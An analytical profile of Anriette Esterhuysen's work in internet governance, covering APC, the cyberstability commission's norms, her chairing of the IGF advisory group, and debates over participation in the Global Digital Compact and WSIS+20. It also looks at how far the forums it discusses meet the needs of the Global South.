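# Anriette Esterhuysen on internet governance, AI governance and the Global South

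## From anti-apartheid information work to global internet policy

Anriette Esterhuysen is a South African specialist in internet governance, meaning the rules, standards and institutions that shape how the internet runs and how people use it. From 2000 to 2017 she led the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international civil-society network on technology and social justice. Until the end of 2021 she chaired the group that advises the UN Secretary-General on the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly UN meeting. She has since turned to the UN's negotiations on digital policy and its new bodies for artificial intelligence. She repeatedly asks who takes part in making the rules, on what terms, and what people in the Global South (the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific) get from it.

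Esterhuysen came to internet policy through libraries and politics rather than engineering. She was active against apartheid from 1980 and worked as a student for the *Weekly Mail*, typing up stories that reporters filed by telephone or on cassette. The paper's lawyers had to clear these stories before printing. She later became chief librarian of the South African Council of Churches, where she trained people in documentation (collecting, indexing and circulating information). In 2024 she told David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights organisation, that her first work with information technology, in the late 1980s, felt like an extension of her political work as a student.

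### SANGONeT and Fidonet

SANGONeT, which Esterhuysen led before she took charge of APC, provided internet connections, technical training and website hosting to NGOs, trade unions and community groups, which commercial providers had little reason to serve. It grew out of a merger between Worknet, a South African member of APC, and an online project of the Development Resources Centre, where Esterhuysen had run information services after her time at the Council of Churches. The Internet Hall of Fame dates her arrival at SANGONeT to 1992, but according to other accounts, she became its first executive director in 1994. The merger may explain the difference in dates.

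SANGONeT also hosted a Fidonet hub, through which universities and NGOs in Malawi, Zambia and Zimbabwe could exchange email with the rest of the world. Fidonet linked bulletin board systems, computers that people dialled into by modem to leave and collect messages. In *Overwriting the early internet in Africa*, an interview published in 2026, Esterhuysen explains that a user rang a local "post office" and dropped off her mail. The messages sat on that server until it dialled another post office, exchanged mail with it and hung up. A reply might take an hour or two days, depending on how often the servers called each other.

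Engineers call this method store-and-forward, and it suited places with few telephones and bad lines. An office could write its mail offline all day and send it all in one short call, so the line had to work for minutes rather than hours. If the call failed, the server could try again. The hub made the expensive long-distance calls and carried everyone's messages in one batch.

Then the commercial internet arrived. It used the TCP/IP protocols and was increasingly designed for users who stayed connected. "It put us back 10 years," Esterhuysen says. By her account, African networks were well ahead by the end of the 1990s, lost access when permanent connections became the norm, and never caught up. She also complains that non-profit providers that would have used free tools such as the Apache web server ended up on a Microsoft package that she considers insecure and badly made.

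This is one pioneer's recollection, without usage figures, and Fidonet could not have delivered the web as people came to know it. But the mechanism she describes is easy to believe, because a service designed around a permanent connection excludes anyone whose telephone line cannot sustain one, even if nobody intended that.

### APC and the United Nations

APC dates from 1990. Esterhuysen first knew it as a member, and she recalls colleagues from Latin America, Asia and central and eastern Europe who had fought for freedom in their own countries and had similar hopes for the technology. She became executive director in 2000 and served until March 2017, according to AfriSIG, the African School on Internet Governance, which she convenes. She then directed APC's global policy and strategy, and now advises it on internet governance. The Internet Hall of Fame inducted her in 2013 for extending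 connectivity in Africa, and the EFF gave her a Pioneer Award in 2015 for her work on human rights online, according to APC's *Breaking barriers*.

Her UN work overlapped with her years at APC. According to the Internet Governance Forum's *Esterhuysen, Anriette*, she served on the UN's task force on information technology from 2002 to 2005 and, from 2003, in a working group on how to finance the spread of that technology. She later joined two groups on the UN's own processes. One proposed improvements to the IGF, and the other discussed "enhanced cooperation", the UN's term for a long dispute over how much say governments should have in internet policy.

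### Multilateral and multistakeholder

Two terms are central to that quarrel. In a multilateral process, governments negotiate and decide, whether or not they consult anyone else. In multistakeholder governance, governments, companies, civil society, technical experts and academics all take part in making policy.

Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a German scholar of internet governance, describes both arrangements in a chapter of Klimburg's collection *New Conditions and Constellations in Cyber* (2021). The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, admits companies as members. They have an equal voice in its technical study groups but no vote in its council or plenipotentiary conference, where states decide. At ICANN, the corporation that coordinates domain names and internet addresses, governments have the weaker role. About 160 of them belong to an advisory committee, whose chair attends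 board meetings without a vote. The board, which represents business, engineers and civil society, makes the decisions. If it rejects the governments' advice, a mediation procedure begins.

Kleinwächter, a former ICANN board member, regards the multistakeholder approach as the only workable one for the internet, but Esterhuysen is more cautious. In an article for the same collection, she and the policy analyst Wim Degezelle wrote that the multilateral system has its own legitimacy and failings, and that the multistakeholder approach is "not a substitute for accountable governance". They argue that open debate among people with different interests makes decisions more effective and durable, whoever finally makes them. This leaves room for governments to decide, but it also leaves open what happens when they hear other views and then ignore them.

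The two models clashed at the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which the UN held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. The United States argued that the private sector ran the internet and that this arrangement worked, while China wanted an intergovernmental treaty. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan set up a Working Group on Internet Governance with members from inside and outside government, which concluded that the internet was too large for any one stakeholder group to manage. In Tunis, heads of state adopted a definition of internet governance that gave governments, the private sector and civil society a part in it "in their respective roles", a phrase that left the roles unsettled. The United States kept its oversight of the domain name system until 2016, but the summit did agree to create the IGF to continue the debate. The IGF first met in Athens in 2006 and discusses policy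 without negotiating binding texts.

### The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace

In 2017 Esterhuysen joined the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, which sought to extend the multistakeholder approach to international security, the field where governments are least inclined to let others take part. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch think tank, had initiated the commission with early money from Microsoft, the Internet Society and the Dutch foreign ministry. The commission had no mandate from any group of states. Its purpose was to propose norms, or voluntary standards of behaviour, for states and everyone else.

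*Advancing Cyberstability* (2019), the final report of the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, lists 28 commissioners from 16 countries. Marina Kaljurand, a former Estonian foreign minister, chaired the commission, followed by co-chairs Michael Chertoff, a former US Secretary of Homeland Security, and Latha Reddy, a former deputy national security adviser of India. Other members included the political scientist Joseph Nye, the Dutch politician Marietje Schaake, Kleinwächter, and specialists from China and Russia.

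Biographies of Esterhuysen give different dates for the end of this work. The CyberPeace Institute says the commission concluded in 2020, and others give 2019. November 2019 is the better date for the end of the drafting, because the commissioners declared their mandate fulfilled in their report that month. But HCSS's page *Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace* shows the commission's activities continuing until a series of papers in December 2021, which still lists Esterhuysen as a commissioner.

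The commissioners started from eleven norms that a UN group of governmental experts had agreed in 2015. Those addressed states. The commission wanted to fill gaps in them and to extend obligations to companies and other non-state actors, since private firms build and run most of the network. It proposed eight norms:

1. Nobody, state or non-state, should intentionally and substantially damage the public core of the internet, or knowingly allow others to.
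2. Nobody should pursue, support or allow cyber operations meant to disrupt the technical infrastructure of elections and referendums.
3. Nobody should tamper with products and services during development or production, or allow tampering, where this could substantially impair the stability of cyberspace.
4. Nobody should commandeer the public's devices for botnets, which are networks of hijacked machines, or for similar purposes.
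5. States should have transparent procedures for deciding whether to disclose software flaws they know about, with a presumption in favour of disclosure.
6. Developers of products on which stability depends should put security first, take reasonable steps to remove serious flaws before release, and deal promptly and openly with those that surface later.
7. States should use laws and other measures to ensure basic cyber hygiene.
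8. Non-state actors should not conduct offensive cyber operations, and states should prevent such operations and respond to them.

The first norm has spread most widely. The commission published it in New Delhi in November 2017, taking up an idea that the Dutch researcher Dennis Broeders had promoted two years earlier. The commissioners used "public core" to mean the parts of the internet that everyone depends on. They listed the equipment and protocols that route data, the systems that assign names and addresses, the cryptography that lets a browser verify a website, the cables and other transmission media, and widely used software and data centres. The 2015 UN norms already protected critical infrastructure, but many people understand that term to mean power, communications or banking. The commissioners doubted that it clearly covered the public core.

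The norm forbids only intentional and substantial damage to the core's "general" availability or integrity, which the commissioners define by its impact on the general population. It doesn't cover an accidental routing error. It also doesn't cover a narrow intelligence operation against a particular target, since the commissioners state that a government supporting the norm may still carry out limited activities that don't substantially affect the public. States can sign such a text without giving up much, but they can also still dispute whether a given attack violated the norm.

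Kleinwächter warned of a different misuse of the norm at an IGF session in December 2021, where he objected to governments that treat a duty to protect the core as a reason to supervise it. In his view, governments following the norm should stay out of the day-to-day management of names and addresses.

Governments have taken up the norms in part. The Paris Call, a French-led and legally non-binding declaration on trust and security in cyberspace, adopted six of the eight by Nye's count. By late 2021 it had the support of 79 governments and 706 companies. Digital Watch's session summary, *Advancing cyberstability* (2019), reports that Reddy also pointed to the European Union's Cybersecurity Act as a sign of the commission's influence.

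The outcome at the UN was more modest. Ingmar Snabilie of the Dutch foreign ministry told the same IGF session that two UN negotiating groups had reached consensus that year, and that both had expressed concern about threats to the general availability or integrity of the internet, according to the transcript in the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2021* (2021). The group of governmental experts placed the public core under the existing norm on critical infrastructure instead of adopting it as a separate norm. The existing norm is addressed to states, so it did not bind companies and other private actors as the commission had wanted. Snabilie considered this progress, though his ministry had helped fund the commission.

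Uptake in documents is a weak measure. The commissioners wrote that norms without consequences for violators become "little more than words on paper", and Nye asked in 2021 whether the existing norms would change anyone's behaviour. APC (2024), as an organisation, was still urging governments and others to focus on enforcing and implementing the norms they already had.

At the 2021 session, Esterhuysen credited support for the public core norm to careful preparation. In making her own case for it, she argued that as internet policy spread across specialised institutions, from cybersecurity bodies to market regulators, those institutions increasingly needed some common principles to keep policy coherent. She hoped the norm would help to establish the core of the internet as a global public good, an idea she took from Angela Merkel.

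In that statement she based her argument on the norm's usefulness and on who had accepted it, and did not claim that the commission had any authority over states. This fits the view in her article with Degezelle that dialogue cannot replace accountable decision-making. But a private commission can still influence what governments negotiate, so its membership matters. Nine of the 28 commissioners came from the United States, two from Africa and one from Latin America.

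According to the session report in Digital Watch's *IGF 2017* (2017), Esterhuysen said that the call to protect the public core could shape internet governance as a whole but needed to address inclusion, which is usually a weakness of such forums. Abdul-Hakeem Ajijola of Nigeria, the other African commissioner, pressed for African participation at the same session, citing the continent's many internet users and its stake in the infrastructure. In November 2019, the month the commission published its final report, the UN Secretary-General appointed Esterhuysen to chair the IGF's advisory group.

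## What the UN Internet Governance Forum is for

The Multistakeholder Advisory Group (MAG), which Esterhuysen chaired in 2020 and 2021, mainly plans the programme of the IGF's annual meeting. It has about 50 members from governments, business, civil society, academia and the technical community (the engineers and organisations that keep the internet running). The Secretary-General appoints the members and their chair. In a December 2019 article for APC, David Souter, a specialist in technology and development who had attended every IGF, called the MAG an "unwieldy conference arrangements committee".

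### What the chair can decide

Besides the annual programme, the MAG works on intersessional activities, in which smaller groups study a topic between meetings. The MAG's role in long-term strategy is unclear. In the IGF's *Some ideas on how to operationalize the MHLB* (2020), members of a MAG working group pointed out that its terms of reference did not explicitly cover long-term strategy, although the MAG had pushed for strategic changes.

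The chair runs the MAG's discussions and can speak for its members once they have agreed on a text. But she does not appoint the members, control the secretariat or choose the host country, though she can lobby for a particular one.

The IGF minutes of 4 February 2021 show these limits. Esterhuysen was co-chairing the working group on strategy with Concettina Cassa, an Italian government official. The group had proposed improvements to the forum, but Esterhuysen told a UN official that it was unclear who was responsible for acting on them, and invited him to a call to work on a joint plan. Another UN official told the meeting that the Secretary-General would make the final decision on a proposed high-level body for the IGF. Esterhuysen had to ask whether the UN department that oversees the forum would be involved in setting up that body.

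### Two years as chair

Esterhuysen was the first civil-society representative to chair the MAG, according to Stiftung Digitale Chancen's *Thank you Berlin, welcome Katowice*. In an interview with APC after her appointment, she said she wanted every member to feel able to contribute, whatever their age, gender, origin or command of English. She also wanted people from developing countries to help design the forum. She wanted governments and companies to stay for difficult conversations, such as those on internet shutdowns, instead of attending only the high-level sessions. The IGF had met in western Europe three times in a row, and she hoped to bring it to the Global South.

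The pandemic upset these plans. The MAG had started preparing a 2020 meeting in Katowice, Poland, but the forum moved online, and Katowice hosted the December 2021 meeting instead. No country in the Global South hosted the IGF during her term. Going online removed the cost of travel and accommodation, which Souter had given as one reason some large countries were poorly represented. But it also made participation depend on a good connection, which many of the people she wanted to reach did not have.

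In November 2021 Esterhuysen signed the IGF Multistakeholder Advisory Group (MAG)'s letter to Secretary-General António Guterres, *The Internet Governance Forum's role in the Global Digital Compact* (2021). The letter lists that year's changes to the programme. The MAG had organised the agenda around fewer issues and changed how it documented outcomes, so that decision-makers could use them more easily. It had added an online preparatory phase before the main meeting, partly to connect it with national and regional forums. The 2021 programme also had tracks for parliamentarians and senior leaders, and the IGF had two new policy networks, on the environment and on universal and meaningful internet access.

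The MAG made these changes, and some had begun before her term. The German government, for example, started the parliamentary track at the 2019 Berlin meeting. The letter gives no evidence that decision-makers used the new documents.

### The dispute over the Leadership Panel

Guterres had asked for most of these changes in his 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation. He also proposed a "strategic and empowered" high-level body that would address urgent issues, coordinate follow-up and pass the forum's ideas to institutions with the power to act on them. In September 2020 members of the MAG's strategy group drafted three versions:

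- a separate body of about 25 ministers, heads of organisations and other prominent people, including the MAG chair;
- a reformed MAG of 40 to 50 people with a leadership team of five or six;
- a single council with two tiers, made up of about 20 senior figures and 30 MAG members.

In all three versions, the senior members would carry messages to decision-makers but would not make policy decisions for the IGF. Some members of the working group worried that requiring senior members to head an organisation might exclude prominent academics and civil-society figures.

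Outside the group, the Just Net Coalition and more than 170 civil-society organisations asked Guterres in March 2021 to shelve the plan. IT for Change's *Over 170 Civil Society Groups Worldwide Oppose Plans for a Big Tech* explains that they expected a privately funded body to become the default top authority on digital policy, dominated by large technology companies. They also argued that the body would contradict what governments had agreed at WSIS, according to the text in ALAI's *Opposition to a Big Tech dominated body for global digital governance*. A separate letter of 23 March on APC's website, copied to Esterhuysen as MAG chair, asked for structured consultation with the next steps announced in advance.

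The argument resumed in November 2021, when the UN called for nominations to what it now called the IGF Leadership Panel. Milton Mueller of the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, and Parminder Jeet Singh of the Indian NGO IT for Change asked Guterres to reverse the decision. They also urged civil society and the technical community not to nominate anyone, because nominations would legitimise the panel, as Singh wrote in *Seeking roll back of the IGF Leadership Panel* (2021). Kleinwächter argued in an email the same day that a boycott would be counterproductive and would weaken civil society's part in global internet policy.

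APC shared the fear that a few powerful private and political interests would impose a top-down approach, and it opposed any new structure outside the IGF that made decisions for the forum's community. It still nominated candidates, but made its participation conditional on a democratic process. At the Katowice meeting, Anita Gurumurthy, also of IT for Change, objected to membership based on financial contributions and said that multistakeholder arrangements with no way to moderate power distract from the responsibilities of states.

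Esterhuysen's recorded comments are about procedure. On 25 November 2021 she forwarded Mueller and Singh's letter to the strategy group and asked only whether members had seen it. At a meeting that day she asked whether the MAG and the panel would interact, and the head of the secretariat promised close cooperation. According to the IGF minutes, which paraphrase her, she later said the UN needed more transparent and systematic processes.

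The letter she signed for the MAG four days later was conciliatory. A Canadian official had suggested a closing sentence about the controversy, according to IGF minutes from October. In the final text, the MAG says only that it trusts the panel's work will complement its own. Esterhuysen signed for a group that included governments, so the letter is weak evidence of what she personally thought of the panel.

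Guterres appointed ten people to the Leadership Panel for 2022 and 2023, among them the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, the journalist Maria Ressa and the Nigerian digital-rights advocate 'Gbenga Sesan. Five others, including the MAG chair, sat on the panel because of the offices they held, according to UN News' *UN chief appoints inaugural Internet Governance Forum Leadership Panel*. Cerf, who worked for Google, was the only one of the ten from a large US technology company, so the first panel was not the corporate takeover critics had predicted.

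The panel's achievements were modest too. At the IGF's 2025 meeting, a panel member said that voluntary funding had risen, but by less than he would have liked. In *Beyond permanence*, Cassa and Esterhuysen (2026) wrote that neither the MAG nor the panel had a clear oversight role. They recommended a review of both bodies, and twice noted that their proposals for the panel applied only if it continued.

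### The connected and the unconnected

Esterhuysen gave her fullest recent account of the IGF on 8 July 2025, at a session of the WSIS Forum, a yearly UN meeting in Geneva. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Celebrating 20 Years of Multistakeholder Engagement* (2025), she said that two conversations had always competed at the IGF. One is about the new and complex problems facing people who have the internet. The other is about the billions who have no access and live where governments, companies and civil society all lack money and infrastructure. Thibaut Kleiner of the European Commission told the same session that only 37 per cent of Africa's population had access.

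In her view, the IGF's structure developed in response to this tension. National and regional forums let people discuss internet policy in their own context, including electricity and basic infrastructure, which she said do not always interest participants from the Global North. Dynamic coalitions, which are self-organised groups focused on a particular subject, brought in community connectivity, public health and the survival of journalism. By her account, the agenda also changed with events. It came to include internet shutdowns as governments grew more aware that the IGF itself could challenge their regimes. Technology companies, once regarded as enablers of free expression, also became a concern.

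Community networks, which local people build and own, are her best example of the forum helping people without internet access. In her 2019 interview she recalled that the usual approach had been to leave areas without coverage to the mobile industry. People who ran community networks kept bringing evidence and policy proposals to IGF sessions, where they met regulators and investors, and she thought this changed how people discussed the problem. She gave no figures on how many networks gained a licence or funding as a result.

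Her account may also point to a weakness in the new structure. If people discuss electricity mainly at regional meetings because participants from richer countries find it dull, the structure has separated the two conversations without getting either side to listen to the other. Cassa and Esterhuysen partly concede this. They count more than 180 national and regional forums, but say these work largely in parallel with the global meeting, with little feedback between levels. They propose a yearly cycle in which these forums submit themes in advance and the global agenda has to reflect them. They also want representatives from the Global North to be trained on the realities and priorities of the Global South.

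### Dialogue or recommendations

At the 2025 session Esterhuysen also argued against making the IGF negotiate recommendations. The forum already publishes "messages" from its annual meeting, which she valued for reflecting many perspectives. She said that calling such texts recommendations would lead people to ask "who's accountable for implementing them?", how to report on follow-up, and who gave the drafters a mandate. Some national and regional forums do issue recommendations, but she said these get very little follow-up.

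The question of mandate is the hardest to answer, because anyone may attend the IGF and a text adopted there would represent the people who had the time and money to come. Souter thought a decision-making role would also stifle real debate, as negotiation does in many meetings between governments. Esterhuysen similarly said in July that she preferred deep debate between people who disagree to "recommendations that might actually go nowhere".

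Esterhuysen called the IGF's influence "immense" and cited the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, a national body with members from government, business and civil society, as an innovation that came from the forum's inclusive process. But Brazil created the committee in 1995, eleven years before the first IGF, so the forum can at most have helped strengthen or spread the model. Craig Stanley-Adamson of the British government gave a better example at the same session, crediting the IGF with helping Africa gain more internet exchange points, where local networks pass traffic directly to each other. Even there, the forum's contribution is hard to separate from that of the engineers and funders who did the work.

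People who want the IGF to produce results have a practical argument, which is that its refusal to negotiate may discourage some of the developing-country governments Esterhuysen wants to attend. Souter observed that many governments do not send representatives to meetings that take no decisions. A ministry with a small travel budget has good reason to skip a discussion and save its money for a negotiation. In the 2025 review of WSIS, some governments tried to give the IGF a governmental track with a mandate to negotiate recommendations, as Kleinwächter reports in CircleID's *WSIS+20*.

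Other critics would keep the forum free of negotiations but make better use of what people say there. Camila Leite Contri of the Brazilian consumer organisation Idec agreed with Esterhuysen about recommendations, but asked for better reporting and for follow-up from one meeting to the next. CircleID's *A Constitutional Moment for the IGF* calls the material from annual meetings a "lost treasure trove", because the reporting lacks coherence and is of little use to readers.

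By April 2026 Esterhuysen had moved some way towards these critics. She and Cassa still insist that the IGF should not negotiate, but they propose a trial in which willing participants would produce policy briefs on one or two subjects a year, with recommendations where appropriate. They took the idea from Jordan Carter of Australia's domain-name administrator, who had suggested age limits for social media as a possible subject. National forums and intersessional groups would discuss the question first. The MAG and secretariat would then combine the results into a short document setting out the options and what each would involve. The document would not have to claim consensus, and named people would deliver it to an institution about to make a decision.

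This partly answers her 2025 questions. Someone would be responsible for delivering the brief, and the IGF could ask the recipients whether they had used it. But nobody would have to carry out a recommendation, and the problem of mandate would return whenever a brief favoured one option, because the MAG and secretariat, which the participants did not elect, would then be choosing among the participants' views.

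The 2026 paper is also more critical of the forum than Esterhuysen had been in Geneva. She and Cassa say that the messages tell the public what people discussed, but that selecting them overnight from workshop organisers' submissions is "not adequate" for influencing policy. They admit that the IGF's impact is very difficult to measure, and complain that some past evaluations read like promotional material. "Immense" is therefore a participant's impression until someone carries out the independent assessment they want, which would ask outsiders what they know and think of the forum.

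### A permanent forum without settled funding

The UN General Assembly made the IGF permanent on 17 December 2025, when it adopted the outcome of WSIS+20, its twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society. Until then, the forum's mandate had to be renewed periodically, and Souter recalled hostility to renewal at the forum's fifth anniversary. According to Kleinwächter, nobody in the final 2025 negotiations challenged making it permanent.

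Governments did not settle how to fund the IGF, but they called for a stronger secretariat and invited the Secretary-General to propose sustainable funding during the Assembly's 80th session, which ended in September 2026. Kleiner had said in July 2025 that the European Union wanted a dedicated director and money from the regular UN budget as well as voluntary contributions. But at an IGF webinar in April 2026, Stanley-Adamson defended voluntary contributions as part of the forum's past success. Relying on voluntary contributions exposes the IGF to its donors' preferences, a weakness critics had also seen in the plan for the high-level body.

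Governments also compromised on their own role. They asked the IGF to work on a dialogue among governments "with the participation of all stakeholders", which is less than a separate negotiating track. Cassa and Esterhuysen want the dialogue to be a substantive response to developing countries' demand for more direct engagement, and think one more slot in the programme would not be enough. They also oppose a parallel process for governments alone.

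Kenya is hosting the 2026 forum, and is the kind of host Esterhuysen had hoped for when she was chair. Guterres appointed Jennifer Chung, a member of the technical community from China, to lead the MAG, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Secretary-General Renews 2026 Internet Governance Forum Multistakeholder Advisory Group Membership*. The organisers had less time than usual to prepare, which the IGF's *Words to action* presents as a chance to make the forum more focused.

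People expect more of the forum now that it is permanent. Mallory Knodel argued in *Shaping What Comes Next* (2026), after an April expert meeting on the forum's future, that its supporters could stop trying to prove that dialogue matters and start showing what it can deliver. A statement published by the IGF in 2026 warned that such spaces can disappear quickly, citing the cancellation of RightsCon, a large conference on technology and human rights. Cassa and Esterhuysen see a danger that permanence without reform will entrench the forum's existing faults.

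### Whether the IGF should handle AI

Esterhuysen thinks the IGF should discuss AI, though she has not set out a detailed role for it. In July 2025 she said the forum had grown into a place to talk about "all aspects of digital governance", and she named people's fear of AI as one of the subjects they can work on together there. In 2026 she and Cassa proposed that the MAG appoint liaisons to AI governance bodies, and that the IGF offer to host wider consultation for the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They do not want the IGF to become the only forum for digital policy. Under their plan, it would debate AI and pass on the results, as it does with other subjects, and governments and other institutions would make the rules.

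As early as 2019, Souter called it "deeply problematic" to extend internet governance as it stood to AI, which is not primarily a product of the internet. He also complained that internet specialists at the IGF discussed subjects such as development and the environment without enough specialists in those subjects. Cassa and Esterhuysen's plan for sessions on education, banking and healthcare would let specialists from those fields lead and choose the starting point. Doing the same for AI would meet part of Souter's objection, if the specialists had a reason to attend.

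## Who is heard in UN digital negotiations

While Esterhuysen was arguing about the future of the IGF, governments at the UN were negotiating two agreements on digital policy. They adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, and in December 2025 they completed WSIS+20, the review that made the IGF permanent. Governments decided the text of both, while companies, civil society and engineers could comment on drafts. Esterhuysen judged both by a standard for participation that came out of two meetings in Brazil.

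### NETmundial and the São Paulo Guidelines

In April 2014, people from governments, business, civil society, the technical community and academia met at the NETmundial conference and agreed on a non-binding statement about how to govern the internet. NETmundial (2014) calls the conference the first of its kind. The statement contains ten principles for making internet policy, which the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br) lists in *Results on Public Online Consultation* (2024). For example, the process should be transparent, accountable and inclusive, with low barriers to entry.

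Participants also revisited the roles of different groups, which the Tunis summit had left unsettled in 2005. They agreed that these roles should be interpreted flexibly, depending on the issue. An NGO can cite this agreement to argue for a bigger part in a negotiation, but no government has to grant it one.

Esterhuysen was on the research team for APC's *Extracting lessons from NETmundial*. In a summary of the study, APC calls the NETmundial meeting a breakthrough, partly because the organisers produced a consensus statement in under six months. But Russia, India and Cuba expressed some dissent over the statement's contents and the process, as did ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation, on behalf of some civil-society participants.

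Putting the 2014 principles into action proved "an uphill battle", according to the EFF, so the Brazilian committee hosted a second meeting, NETmundial+10, in São Paulo on 29 and 30 April 2024. Beforehand, the organisers ran a two-week online consultation that drew 154 contributions, according to their final report, NETmundial+10 (2024). They asked whether people outside government should be able to observe and contribute to multilateral negotiations. They also noted that states often did not show how they had used outside comments.

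Valeria Betancourt, Esterhuysen's colleague at APC, co-chaired the organising committee, and Gurumurthy of IT for Change was a member, according to the mailing-list message *NetMundial+10*. Esterhuysen co-moderated the session on coordinating the Compact, WSIS+20 and the IGF, according to Digital Watch's *Process coordination*.

The participants' statement, NETmundial+10 (2024), was again non-binding. It includes the São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines. In *NETmundial+10*, Maemura (2024), a member of the organising committee, counts 13 guidelines and 12 process steps, and puts attendance at about 450 people on site and 250 online. Civil society made up 36 per cent and governments 17 per cent, so most of those who agreed on the Guidelines did not represent the governments that would have to apply them in UN negotiations.

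### Consultation on the Compact

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology, ran much of the consultation on the Compact. In October 2023 he told the IGF in Kyoto that more than 7,000 entities had contributed, and that his team and budget were very small. According to the captions in the IGF's *Global Digital Compact And Beyond* (2023), Betancourt complained at the same session that civil society lacked timely information and did not know how officials would use its input.

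Esterhuysen, who co-moderated the session, credited the process with making internet-governance specialists, who she said tend to become "quite insular", think about their place in the world. But she gave her "total support" to Jordan Carter, who had asked governments to move from consulting other groups to involving them in the negotiations. Gill replied that nobody had a perfect way to do this. He pointed to the talks on a cybercrime treaty, where negotiators briefed outsiders between sessions, and urged people to work with their own governments and join national delegations. That advice helps only where governments are willing, and an online participant later asked what would happen where they did not want to work with critical voices.

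Betancourt and Esterhuysen's 2025 article *The WSIS+20 Review* looks back at the Compact. They adapted it from a statement by APC, so it gives the organisation's position as well as their own. They credit UN officials with "huge efforts", but say that many, if not most, non-government participants found the consultation insufficiently interactive or inclusive. They consider this understandable because the Compact was essentially a multilateral process with multistakeholder input as "an add-on". If they are right, more consultations of the same kind would not have solved the problem.

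They compare this with the original WSIS negotiations, where governments sometimes threw civil society out of the room, but outsiders could comment on the latest draft at every plenary session. Some of those outsiders came from supposedly non-governmental organisations that governments had set up, which made it harder for civil society to agree.

The article uses three of the São Paulo process steps to show what should change.

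In Step 6, on dialogue, Betancourt and Esterhuysen describe consultations in which speakers take turns making two-minute statements while most governments are absent. They do not count this as dialogue. Nobody has to answer a point or explain a disagreement, and governments can go on to negotiate without having heard the arguments.

Under Step 8, officials should adapt the draft to take account of comments, and report publicly how they considered them and why. Otherwise, the authors write, comments go into a "black box". With 7,000 contributors and a small staff, Gill could hardly have answered everyone individually. But officials could group similar proposals and give reasons for accepting or rejecting each group. An NGO would then know whether officials had rejected its proposal or never considered it.

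Under Step 11, governments and others should answer for how inclusive their decisions were, whether they kept to the resulting agreements, and whether those agreements improved people's lives. The step does not specify who would hold a government to account, and the guidelines are non-binding, so they give nobody the power to do it.

They take a more practical example from an April 2025 meeting in Geneva, where the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development was negotiating a resolution on progress since WSIS. The non-state participants who had registered did not receive the draft. After civil society complained, the secretariat emailed it to those in the room who provided an address. Until then, these participants could not discuss the text or check whether it reflected their comments, so neither step 6 nor step 8 was possible.

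The secretariat's response suggests that this failure was easy to correct, but the correction depended on somebody in the room complaining. Betancourt and Esterhuysen want the commission to explain its procedures for outsiders in advance, instead of on request or at the chair's discretion. This would provide a little of the accountability in step 11, because participants could hold the chair to a published rule. Betancourt and Esterhuysen would also apply the Guidelines to their own side, and ask the MAG, the Leadership Panel and national forums to review their practices.

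### Digital justice and what the Compact leaves alone

At another Kyoto session, whose captions appear in the IGF's *A Global Compact for Digital Justice* (2023), Esterhuysen also objected that the UN's proposals for the Compact dealt with internet access in a "rather tokenistic way". She gave the example of Nigeria, where, as she recalled the figures, 140 million people had not been online in the previous three months. Many had coverage but could not afford to use it, or had no device. The government was still investing heavily in digital public services that these people could not reach. She suggested that the Compact set detailed targets for one well-understood problem, such as digital inequality.

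Esterhuysen thought the UN was responding to a story that large technology companies had created about the power and danger of their products. She said striking Hollywood writers and actors understood AI's challenges more clearly than the UN did, because workers were part of the conversation. She also wanted environmental defenders to take part in talks on technology and climate. Her complaints about process and content are connected, since officials who do not consult the people a technology affects may miss the problems it causes them.

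She said this in 2023, before governments had started negotiating, so her remarks are about early proposals, mainly a policy brief by the Secretary-General. One of the diplomats leading the process told the same session that there was "no digital compact now", only a collection of ideas, and asked the critics to put a shorter list in writing. Esterhuysen also blamed civil society for responding to the UN's list of topics instead of setting its own terms, and said the MAG had made a similar mistake when it planned the IGF's programme.

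She returned to the subject at the 2024 IGF, after governments had adopted the Compact. Opening a session there and speaking partly for APC, she defined digital justice as more equal and democratic participation in the information society. She said people should have access to digital tools that lets them improve their own lives and their communities. People from civil society and the Global South should help set the agenda as well as attend the meetings. Women should be able to influence how the internet develops, which in her view requires changing power structures as well as including a woman on a panel.

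Luca Belli, a Brazilian law professor, told that session that the Compact was a good collection of aspirations with almost nothing about implementation. Esterhuysen agreed and added that a large technology company could probably endorse it and continue with "some of those problematic practices". She recalled that WSIS had the same weakness. Many participants in 2005 had wanted concrete targets and reports from each country but did not get them.

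Isabel de Sola of the UN technology envoy's office defended the Compact, saying that governments had added equity, the idea that people with greater needs should receive more, to earlier commitments on inclusion and equality. She also linked the Compact's goals to recent developments, including an American court challenge to Google's power in search and Australian limits on children's access to social media. Belli answered that the Compact had not caused the developments UN officials cited. His objection is convincing, because an agreement deserves little credit for decisions that courts and legislatures would have made without it.

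In her remark about endorsement, Esterhuysen was judging how little the Compact demands, and she did not name a company that had behaved this way. The Guidelines she prefers have the same weakness. A government can welcome them and still exclude everyone else from the negotiations, as happened at the end of WSIS+20.

### Participation and money in WSIS+20

In February 2025 governments agreed on the procedure for the WSIS+20 review. They promised to consult all relevant stakeholders before negotiating and to invite some of them to speak at the final high-level meeting. Consultation then ran from June to November, through several drafts. Farzaneh Badii, founder of the research group Digital Medusa, praised the consultation as comprehensive and said the first full draft was strong and incorporated civil society input.

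Badii was speaking at an ICANN meeting in Dublin in October 2025, on a panel that included Esterhuysen. According to the paraphrase in Global Partners Digital's *Bridging Perspectives at ICANN84* (2025), Esterhuysen reminded the audience that for many states and other participants from the Global South, WSIS is fundamentally about digital development. She called digital inequality the unfulfilled promise of the original summit. She also asked for financing beyond market-driven models and highlighted proposals for a task force on funding digital inclusion.

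Negotiations among governments entered their final stage on 9 December. According to Kleinwächter's account for CircleID, governments went through the text line by line until most of its 127 paragraphs were in dispute. The two ambassadors in charge circulated a compromise, but governments challenged 55 of its paragraphs. Another version also failed, and the president of the General Assembly worked out the final text overnight.

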